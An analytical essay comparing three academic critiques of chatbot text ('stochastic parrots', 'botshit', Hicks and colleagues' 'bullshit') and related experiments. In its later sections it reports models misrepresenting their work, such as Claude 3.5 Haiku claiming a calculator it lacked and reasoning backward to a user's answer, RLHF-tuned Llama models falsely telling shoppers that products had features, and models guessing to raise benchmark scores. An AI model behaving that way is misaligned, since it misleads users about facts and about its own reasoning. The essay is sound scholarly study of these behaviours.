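# Michael Townsen Hicks's claim that ChatGPT is bullshit, compared with "stochastic parrots" and "botshit"

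## Where the three terms come from and what they mean

Academic critics use "stochastic parrot", "botshit" and "bullshit" for large language models or the text they produce. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on one. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used "stochastic parrot" for a language model that combines words by probability, without reference to their meaning. *Beware of botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024) used "botshit" for false or made-up chatbot output that a person uncritically uses for a task. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, 2024) took "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for what people say or write without caring whether it is true.

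The three terms refer to different things, though writers often treat them as one complaint. A stochastic parrot is a kind of program. Botshit is something a person makes from a program's mistakes. Bullshit, as Hicks and colleagues use the word, is everything the program produces, including correct answers.

### How a language model produces text

All three papers start from the same mechanics. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, summarized them in UW News' *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), saying that developers train the system to predict what comes next from the text so far. Each prediction is of a token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Hannigan and colleagues give the example that, in English,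 "pasta" follows "eat" far more often than "chaos" does. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text, and nobody has to label sentences as true or false.

To write a reply, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. If s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is exp(s_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(s_j/T) over all tokens j. Suppose the only possible tokens are "pasta", with a score of 2, and "chaos", with a score of 0. The program picks "pasta" 88% of the time at T = 1 and 73% of the time at T = 2. Higher temperatures give livelier text and, as Hicks and colleagues point out, more falsehoods.

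A model that has had only this training continues text, which is not the same as answering questions helpfully. So developers train it further on human judgments, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hannigan and colleagues, who follow an account by OpenAI's own researchers, break it into three steps:

1. People write the answers they would like to see to a small set of prompts, about 12,000 of them, and developers train the model on those answers.
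2. People rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer.
3. An algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

During RLHF, accuracy matters only to the extent that raters notice and reward it. Hicks and colleagues omit RLHF from their description of ChatGPT. This is a gap in their argument about what ChatGPT is designed to do, because RLHF is the stage where the designers' wishes shape the model most directly.

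### Liars and bullshitters

Frankfurt was writing about people in "On Bullshit", which he published as an essay in 1986 and as a short book in 2005. On the usual philosophical definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe. A liar therefore has to consider what he believes is true in order to lead someone away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't have to consider the truth at all.

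Frankfurt wrote that the bullshitter's "intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it", in a passage reproduced in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Bullshit can therefore be true. Suppose a tourist asks the way to the station, which is to the left. A liar who knows this points right, while a bullshitter who doesn't know, and doesn't like to admit it, confidently points left. The bullshitter's answer is still bullshit, even though it happens to be correct. Frankfurt nonetheless thought bullshit more dangerous than lying, because the liar still distinguishes true from false.

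Frankfurt's account is unclear about whether a bullshitter must deceive, which matters a good deal when the speaker is a machine. He says the bullshitter deceives us about what he is up to by passing himself off as someone trying to tell the truth. But some of Frankfurt's own examples don't fit this. When Fania Pascal was ill, she told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. As Hicks and colleagues observe, she was hardly trying to fool him about how much she knew of the feelings of run-over dogs. Because Frankfurt's text supports both readings, Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while hard bullshit also requires the speaker to hide that indifference.

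### Three papers for different readers

The "stochastic parrots" paper dates from the autumn of 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, when Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. Its authors were linguists and specialists in AI ethics, writing for researchers who build language technology. They were worried about the growing size of language models. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion by early 2021, more than four thousand times as many. Bender and colleagues asked whether anyone had thought enough about the downsides, and most of the paper deals with energy use, biased and undocumented training data, and research effort that goes into beating benchmarks.

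The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears late in the paper, in a passage on why people find meaning in generated text. Languages pair form, the words as strings of symbols, with meaning, which is what those words connect to outside language. A language model's training data contain only form. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this point in 2020 with an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. Bender and colleagues concluded that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" is a technical word meaning governed by probability.

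The paper became news before it was published. According to Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender for New York Magazine, Google approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to take their names off. Gebru refused, and lost her job in December 2020. Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost hers in February 2021. Both women regard this as retaliation. The press coverage Bender lists on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page goes back to December 3, 2020, three months before she and her co-authors presented the work at a conference in March 2021. Four days after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", which suggests that the phrase had spread widely and done little damage.

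"Botshit" comes from the management researchers Timothy Hannigan, Ian McCarthy and André Spicer. "Bullshit" was already a technical term in their field, and McCarthy and Spicer had both written about bullshit in the workplace before chatbots came along. The three write for "managers and other professionals" who use chatbots at work. They keep the usual word "hallucination" for chatbot output that is untrue, nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and define botshit as hallucinated content "that a human uncritically uses for a task".

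Under that definition, untrue chatbot output becomes botshit only when somebody uses it. Until then, chatbot output is at best what they call "provisional knowledge". In a pair of examples, a person who makes up the evidence for a report and presents it to others produces bullshit, while a person who fills the report with untrue material from a chatbot produces botshit. They therefore advise sorting tasks by how much accuracy matters and how easily a user can check the answer.

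Hicks, Humphries and Slater are philosophers at the University of Glasgow, and their paper appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. They argue that investors, policymakers and the public decide how to treat chatbots largely based on metaphors, and that "hallucination" is a bad one because it suggests a machine that perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. Their abstract, which Language Log reprints, applies the word "bullshit" both to ChatGPT's falsehoods and to "the overall activity of large language models". They define bullshit broadly, as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth.

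### Who took what from whom

Botshit predates the paper by Hicks and colleagues, so it cannot be an extension of their argument, although some web pages present it as one. In their preprint, Hannigan and colleagues treat December 10, 2023 as the present day. Mahony, a communications officer at Spicer's university, explained the word in a press release in January 2024, five months before Hicks and colleagues published. The mix-up may come from the journal version of the botshit paper, which appeared in the fifth issue of *Business Horizons* for 2024.

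Hannigan and colleagues' account of botshit draws on the parrots paper, which they cite along with Frankfurt, and their opening section is titled "Who's a pretty Polly". But they use the image loosely. Spicer told Mahony that chatbots, like a parrot, "excel at regurgitating learned content", whereas Bender's parrot recombines what it has picked up. The difference matters here because a program that only repeated its training data would have a hard time inventing a court case.

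Hannigan and colleagues rely on the magazine profile for the step from mimicry to bullshit. They write that "computational linguists" explain how language models are great at mimicry and bad at facts, which makes them a beguiling, amoral technology for bullshitting. They cite Weil, whose profile does contain those words, along with a comparison to Frankfurt's bullshitter. But Weil is a features writer, and the words are her own; she is not quoting Bender at that point. A reader of the botshit paper could easily conclude that the linguists behind "stochastic parrots" had also called language models bullshitters, which the citation does not support.

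Hicks and colleagues cite neither the parrots paper nor the botshit paper, but they quote at length from another paper Bender co-wrote, *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022). It argues against plans, mainly Google's, to replace lists of search results with answers from a language model. In the quoted passage, Shah and Bender say that language models are prone to "making stuff up" because they were not designed to express any underlying body of information and only manipulate form. This applies the parrots argument to search and supports Hicks and colleagues' claim.

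In a footnote on the same page, Shah and Bender take the phrase back. They write that language models are "not even making things up", because the models only generate plausible strings and the reader supplies any meaning. Hicks and colleagues do not quote this footnote, which fits their claim less well because a bullshitter has to be saying something.

Hicks and colleagues were not the first to apply Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to chatbots either. Weil did so in March 2023, and by that April the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu had made most of the same argument in *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*, an opinion piece for the online science magazine Undark. They objected that "hallucination" implies perception, and that both it and the rival term "confabulation" imply a malfunction. They wrote that ChatGPT is working as designed when it puts the population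 of Mars at 2.5 billion.

They also anticipated the objection that bullshitting takes intent and a program has none. They answered that somebody must have the intent, but it can be the people who design a system to impress its users without taking care that it tells them the truth. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, made a similar point in June 2024 with the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". One of his commenters asked whether the Glasgow paper was supposed to be a new insight. The label was not new, but Hicks and colleagues added the distinction between soft and hard bullshit, which gave them a way to defend the claim even if a chatbot intends nothing.

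The stochastic parrots paper also touches briefly on indifference to truth. Bender and colleagues foresaw misuses in which the people who deploy a model "have no investment in the truth of the generated text", such as services that write term papers to order, where the indifference is the vendor's and the customer's.

The three terms overlap so much that later writers merge them. In *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*, Johnson and Hyland-Wood (2024) write that Hannigan and colleagues coined "botshit" for "the specific creation of Frankfurtian bullshit by chatbots", a definition that no longer includes the human user. They also credit both papers with the view that chatbots bullshit because they do not comprehend the meaning of their responses. This combines Bender's point about comprehension with Hicks's claim that chatbots bullshit and Hannigan's term for it.

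Johnson and Hyland-Wood's own example shows the distinction that gets lost between bullshit and botshit. They asked three versions of ChatGPT for the standard academic references on a technical topic, found that most of the papers did not exist, and called them bullshit. Hicks and colleagues would agree, and would also call any genuine references in the list bullshit. Hannigan and colleagues would not call any of the list botshit, because Johnson and Hyland-Wood checked the references before relying on them.

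## What each argument says is wrong with chatbot text

Bender and colleagues object to the idea that a program can learn meaning from text, Hicks and colleagues to what a chatbot is for, and Hannigan and colleagues to how people use its answers. They therefore reach different verdicts on the references Johnson and Hyland-Wood got from ChatGPT.

### Form without meaning

The reasoning behind "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper. They treat meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents that people use them to convey. Those intents are usually about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Understanding an expression means finding the right intent. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on text alone can't learn which intents go with which expressions, however much text it is trained on, because the text contains only the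 expressions.

Their octopus thought experiment illustrates this. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen anything on land, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well and can reply admiringly when A describes a home-made coconut catapult. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks, so it can't work out what A should do.

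The octopus story supports two claims. The first is that understanding means linking words to something beyond words, which the octopus doesn't do even when its small talk is flawless. The second is that a system with only the form of language will fail in new situations. This prediction is easier to attack, because language models are trained on far more text than two castaways could telegraph, including a lot about bears.

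In May 2026, in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender wrote that "stochastic parrots" is a description, not a hypothesis. If so, a good test score can't refute it, but nobody can use it alone to predict what chatbots will get wrong. She also allowed that models trained on images as well as text may have a thin kind of understanding. That fits the 2020 argument, since a captioned picture pairs words with something outside language. It also means that the original description fits today's image-reading chatbots less exactly than the text-only models of 2021.

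Bender and colleagues argue that text with no meaning behind it reads well because readers supply the meaning themselves. When people talk, each builds a picture of what the other knows and wants. Readers do the same with writers they have never met, and they keep doing it when there is no writer. One of their examples concerns machine translation, where a human author did mean something. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The police took the fluent translation to be what the man meant.

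Bender and colleagues object to more than the errors in generated text. They also object that such text can enter a conversation with no person or organization accountable for whether it is true, and that readers treat it as though someone were.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks and colleagues argue by cases that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its output is true. If it does have intentions, they follow its design, which is to produce text that a person might have written. Such text is often true, because people are right more often than chance would predict. But good human bullshit also contains plenty of truth, because truth makes the rest convincing.

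Hicks and colleagues consider the objection that the no-intentions half of their claim is too easy to satisfy, since a rock also has no intentions but isn't a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that is typically meaningful, and that it seems to perform speech acts, such as asserting things, independently of its users and designers. It also differs from a thesaurus that a student uses to sound clever, because a thesaurus doesn't compose the essay.

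This is a fair answer, but it means giving up the claim that a lack of intentions is enough for bullshit. ChatGPT differs from the rock because its makers built it to produce sentences that look like attempts at the truth. Both halves of the argument therefore rest on a claim about design.

Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about calling ChatGPT's output hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead. One of their arguments is that ChatGPT's function could amount to such an intention. Developers refined ChatGPT by a process much like artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing something like goals, as it gives the heart the function of pumping blood. ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, which they take to mean getting readers to believe that a being with beliefs and intentions wrote the text.

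In their other argument, Hicks and colleagues use the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may treat a system as if it had beliefs and wants when that helps us predict what it will do. They say anyone who treats ChatGPT as wanting to tell the truth will predict its behavior badly. Anyone who thinks it hallucinates will try to correct what it "sees", an approach they say has had limited success. They think treating it as a hard bullshitter gives better predictions.

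Both arguments depend on the assumption that ChatGPT poses as a person, but its answers have described it as an AI language model from the start. Hicks and colleagues fall back on the claim that someone involved is deceiving someone else. For example, a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay wants the marker to think that an attentive student wrote it. That is surely hard bullshit, but the student is the one bullshitting.

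### Predicting and knowing

Hannigan and colleagues distinguish predicting an answer from knowing it. A chatbot predicts which words would suit the prompt. Knowing, as they describe it, takes judgment and some method for telling true from false, such as the scientific method, and a chatbot has neither. They cite TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of four language models with 817 questions on 38 subjects. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. These figures are old, but the argument depends only on chatbots sometimes producing fluent falsehoods.

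Hannigan and colleagues say that a chatbot can't lie, because it doesn't know what its answers mean, and they reserve "bullshit" for content that humans make up. People bullshit because others expect them to have an opinion, because they think they will get away with it, or because their bosses do it too. Hannigan and colleagues suggest that the same reasons probably explain why people pass on chatbot errors. They say these reasons don't explain why chatbots make the errors, which they attribute to the limits of the technology.

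Only the "stochastic parrots" argument, by Bender and colleagues, relies on chatbots' lack of understanding. Human bullshitters understand their own sentences, so ChatGPT could understand everything it produced and still be a bullshitter in Hicks's sense. A chatbot that understood its answers and aimed at the truth could still make mistakes, and a careless manager could turn them into botshit by pasting them into a report.

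The first two arguments are even in tension with each other. Bender denies that a text-only model has access to meaning, while Hicks and colleagues rely on the sentences being meaningful to distinguish ChatGPT from a rock. In a footnote, they suggest that even if the output means nothing, we could still talk about it as if it expressed propositions. Hannigan and colleagues use both the parrot image and Frankfurt's account of bullshit, but they don't need to settle whether the output has meaning because their advice to managers would be the same either way.

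### One sentence in a report

Suppose a consultant asks a chatbot who coined the term "open innovation" and puts the answer in a report. Hannigan and colleagues use this question, to which the right answer is Henry Chesbrough, and give Michael Porter as an example of a wrong answer. The consultant may or may not check what the chatbot said. If the answer is false and the consultant does check it, suppose the source contains the same mistake.

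| The chatbot's sentence | Bender and colleagues | Hicks and colleagues | Hannigan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, checked | Output of a stochastic parrot | Bullshit | Not botshit |
| True, unchecked | Output of a stochastic parrot | Bullshit | Depends on which of their definitions applies |
| False, checked | Output of a stochastic parrot | Bullshit | Not botshit, though still wrong |
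| False, unchecked | Output of a stochastic parrot | Bullshit | Botshit |

Checking a chatbot's sentence doesn't change whether "stochastic parrot" or Hicks's "bullshit" applies, because both terms depend on how the sentence was produced. Checking still matters for Bender and colleagues, who worry about text that nobody takes responsibility for, because a consultant who has checked the sentence can take responsibility for it.

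The consultant who checks is a harder case for Hicks and colleagues. Their definition makes the chatbot's sentence bullshit but not the consultant's repetition of it, because the consultant cares whether it is true. But they also quote Frankfurt's remark that bullshit is still bullshit when someone repeats it, as long as its originator didn't care whether it was true. The Chesbrough sentence would then still be bullshit in the finished report, however carefully the consultant had verified it. That seems wrong, and they would do better to drop the rule. They have no such difficulty with a consultant who doesn't check or care, because that consultant is also a bullshitter by their definition.

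One entry in the last column is unclear because the botshit paper defines the term in two ways. In the abstract, Hannigan and colleagues say that "untruthful" content becomes botshit when people use it, but in the main text they say that content "potentially containing a hallucination" does. Under the abstract's definition, a consultant who pastes in the incorrect answer, "Porter", without checking it has produced botshit, while one who does the same with the correct answer, "Chesbrough", has not. Under the main text's definition, both have.

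The botshit paper's own subtypes are hard to reconcile with its stricter wording. "Intrinsic" botshit contradicts the model's training data, while "extrinsic" botshit can be neither supported nor refuted by that data, such as a chatbot's guess about the secret business plans of the social media platform X. Such a guess could turn out to be right, and it would apparently still count as botshit once somebody used it. The looser wording also suits the paper's purpose better, since a manager can control whether staff check an answer but not whether an unchecked answer is true.

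### Objections to the bullshit claim

Most of the philosophical criticism has targeted Hicks and colleagues, and some critics would drop the psychological vocabulary altogether. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" all fail as metaphors. They say a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because it is unclear which features of one correspond to which features of the other, or because the thing we are supposed to understand already is itself obscure, as in "life is hell".

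"Bullshit" looks vulnerable on the last count because Frankfurt's readers disagree about whether it requires deceit. Hicks and colleagues could answer that they use "soft bullshit" literally, not as a metaphor, and that ChatGPT either meets their definition or doesn't. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, is less dismissive of the word and explains when it is a good idea to call bullshit on a chatbot. Doing so requires knowing both how the models work and what bullshit is.

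Fisher (2024) doubts that a language model meets the definition. A bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of what she says, so she must be saying something, and on the standard philosophical view, saying something requires intentions. When the wind in the trees makes a "shhh" sound, it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Hicks and colleagues had conceded part of this before her paper appeared, admitting in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that treating ChatGPT as a partner in conversation may be "a bit of a pretense".

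Fisher's solution is a definition that doesn't require a speaker. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as responding to a fact-seeking prompt with propositional content (content that can be true or false) without having assessed whether it is true. A model that simply generates the next word does this all the time, but a system that checks its answers first does not, so she concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to.

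In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced an account of him falling in during the summer of 1992, in front of photographers. In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of it. She wondered whether ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, but notes that other users were still getting false accounts, so the episode proves little. Systems that look up documents before answering, or pass calculations to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha, are better evidence that checking is possible. Their sources may be poor and their answers false, but Fisher points out that a person who relies on bad evidence isn't bullshitting either.

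Hicks and colleagues reject this cure in their original paper. They argue that a chatbot with a database writes its queries the way it writes everything else, by estimating what a query would look like, and uses the results to make its text more convincing. They cite tests from 2023 in which GPT-4 often failed to put problems into a form that Wolfram Alpha could use. These failures show that the check was unreliable, which Fisher's account allows for. If the answer changes when the check contradicts it, it is hard to see why the whole system should count as indifferent to the truth.

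Other critics would judge the text rather than the machine. According to Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk on the dispute, Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) have three complaints about Hicks and colleagues. First, models that developers tune for correctness do seem to track the truth. Second, comparing models with human bullshitters, who could care about the truth but don't, treats them too much like people. Third, if every output is bullshit, the word can't be used to pick out the bad ones. Wyatt illustrates the last complaint with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reviews a draft of his and finds real flaws in its arguments. Hicks and colleagues must call both answers bullshit, while most people would use the word only for the first.

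Wyatt therefore proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He adapts this from the philosopher Florian Cova, who pointed out that people can bullshit while respecting the truth. Cova's example is a restaurant that sells sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". By Wyatt's definition, "Porter" is bullshit in the consultant's report and "Chesbrough" is not, whether or not anyone checks.

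This matches ordinary usage better, but it covers too much. It counts both a clever lie and a careful researcher's honest mistake as bullshit, because neither furthers any of the hearer's aims. Frankfurt used the word to distinguish bullshit from lying.

The latest of these rebuttals is *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) by Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool. He says that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan do not fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), a shorter version for Times Higher Education, he argues that a bullshitter disregards the truth for an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true, but isn't bullshitting because the actor has no such motive. Routledge says a chatbot has none either.

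Hicks and colleagues reply that the damage Frankfurt feared, a loss of respect for the difference between true and false, follows whether or not anybody means to deceive. The comparison with an actor is also weak, because nobody in the theatre has asked a factual question. Fisher's condition about fact-seeking prompts therefore excludes the actor without referring to motives.

Routledge's other argument, that a model can track the truth indirectly, is stronger. A compass needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well a model tracks the truth depends on its training data and fine-tuning.

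Hicks and colleagues would reply that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance and still not care about the truth. That is a good reply when the speaker is a person, because we can find out what a person is after. But Hicks and colleagues infer ChatGPT's aims from what its developers selected for, and Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of fine-tuning. If selection for human-sounding text gives ChatGPT the goal of sounding human, then by the same reasoning selection for accurate answers gives it some goal of being accurate, though perhaps a weak one, given the limits of human raters. Researchers can measure how indifferent a model is to the truth after such training, and some have built a "Bullshit Index" to do so.

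## What experiments on language models show

All three critiques make claims about how language models work, and researchers have tested some of them, though no experiment can settle what the word "bullshit" ought to mean or whether a sentence that nobody meant has a meaning. If a chatbot is indifferent to the truth, as Hicks and colleagues say, its assertions shouldn't depend much on what information it has. Hicks and colleagues also say that the same process runs whether an answer is true or false, which researchers can check by looking inside a model. Bender calls "stochastic parrot" a description, but "haphazardly stitching together" words is a description of a mechanism and could be wrong. Hannigan and colleagues' argument requires only that chatbots produce fluent falsehoods, so the relevant experiments measure how often chatbots do this.

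### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number, the Bullshit Index. It compares what a model "believes" with what it asserts. To measure the belief, p, they put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to the answer that the statement is true. The claim, y, is 1 if the model asserts the statement in conversation and 0 if it denies it. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y:

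r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts.

Suppose a shopper asks whether each of four televisions has an OLED screen, and a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 that they do. The standard deviation of these probabilities is 0.316. Four models with the same probabilities might answer as follows.

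| | Sincere | Lying | Overselling | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belief 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Belief 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Belief 0.1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correlation r | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1 |

The sincere model and the lying model get the same low score, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar also keeps track of the truth. But the index can't score a model that always says yes, even though such a model is about as indifferent to the truth as possible. If the overselling model said yes to all four, μ₀ would have no values to average.

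In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues had a model advise shoppers who could see only the prices of three products and wanted a particular feature. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the model was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it lacked the feature, or told nothing about it. They ran two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified the answers.

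Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and 11.8% of cases where the claim contradicted its information. Afterwards the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%, and the Bullshit Index had risen by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the facts, more than confused about them. In one example, a shopper wanted an OLED television, and the product data didn't specify the panel type for two of the sets. Before RLHF, Llama-2-7b told the shopper this. Afterwards it said that both could deliver "deeper blacks".

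This is good evidence that a chatbot can behave like a bullshitter, but it points to a different cause from the one Hicks and colleagues give. They derive ChatGPT's indifference from next-word prediction. Llama-3-8b also predicts the next word, yet its information guided most of its answers until developers rewarded it for pleasing shoppers. RLHF does not always have this effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that it has reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

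Liang and colleagues also report index scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would make both almost perfectly indifferent to the truth. These scores deserve little weight. The correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give scores of 0.52 and 0.87, so at least one set of numbers is wrong. The test also used only scenarios in which the product had a known drawback. An honest model would believe and say much the same thing every time, so there would be little variation for a correlation to measure. The prompts also often told the model to sell, which gave it a motive for bullshit. One made it a car salesperson with a car whose engine misfired.

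Liang and colleagues openly make the large assumption that p is a belief, and they treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. This assumption fits the view of Hicks and colleagues fairly well. They doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs, but they ask whether its utterances would match its beliefs if it had any, and say that a mismatch would point to lies or bullshit. The assumption fits poorly with Bender's account of a text-only model, in which the multiple-choice answer and the sales talk are both just form, and p is the probability of a string. On that account, a high index would mean that the program gives inconsistent answers in two formats, and would not be evidence that it believes anything about televisions.

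### Inside one model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, reaches its answers. They built a simplified stand-in for the model out of parts called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as Texas, and mapped which features influenced which. Then they suppressed or boosted those features in the real model to see whether its answers changed as they had predicted from the map.

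The researchers compared three arithmetic problems. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and a map of its internal steps showed it computing the square root of 64. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. They call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The third problem used the same cosine, but the user suggested that multiplying it by 5 gave 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and gave 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's working changed to fit. In the square-root problem, it kept getting 8 for the root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

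Hicks and colleagues say that the same process occurs when ChatGPT's output is true as when it is false. That is correct about the last step, since the program always picks a token from a list of probabilities. But people also produce one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and how the speaker arrives at the word matters more. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this differed from case to case. Some answers depended on something relevant to the truth and others didn't, which is close to Frankfurt's own distinction. This is different from whether the answers were true, because a guess can be lucky and a calculation can go wrong. On this evidence, "bullshit" describes some of a model's answers well, but not all of them, much as Fisher argued.

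Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism that affects whether the model answers. By default, a group of "can't answer" features pushes it to decline, but features for familiar people and topics suppress that group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines with an apology when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

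The same mechanism helps explain a false reference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. His familiar name partly switched off the "can't answer" features, even though the model lacked the answer. Suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made it decline. So the error came from a failure in a mechanism that normally holds the model back when it lacks an answer. This counts against one of Hicks and colleagues' reasons for rejecting the word "hallucination", which is that nothing unusual happens when a chatbot gets something wrong. Their description fits better when the same model continues a text outside its role as an assistant, as when it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

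In one experiment relevant to the parrot description, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The researchers found a direct link between the two cities, which the model could have picked up from its training text, but they also found an intermediate step for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence against the claim that the model stitches text together "haphazardly", but Bender could still say it does so "without any reference to meaning", because the Texas features come from text and connect words only to other words.

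Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the model looks much more like a parrot. They asked it to put together the first letters of four words, and it assembled the word piece by piece, without representing the whole word internally until it had written it.

These are all selected examples from one model. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they can't rule out that they missed some calculation the model did on the cosine. A few examples are still enough to count against a claim about everything a language model produces, but they don't show how common each kind of answer is.

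### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, give a mathematical explanation of why models produce falsehoods. Take all the plausible statements a model could produce and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now use the model as a classifier, counting it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, and test it on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. They prove that

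error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is and is usually small after the first stage of training. Birthdays show how this works. Nothing about a stranger's name reveals the date, so a model that never saw the date in training can do little better than chance, and its misclassification rate is close to one half. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny as well. The model will therefore be wrong nearly every time it states such a birthday.

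The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on next-word prediction. It is a more exact version of Hannigan and colleagues' view that chatbot errors come from the limits of the technology. But a model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that models often don't because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

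In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If the penalty for an error is k points, a model with a chance c of being right has an expected score of c − k(1 − c) for answering. This is above zero only when c is above k/(1 + k), so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, and more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3.

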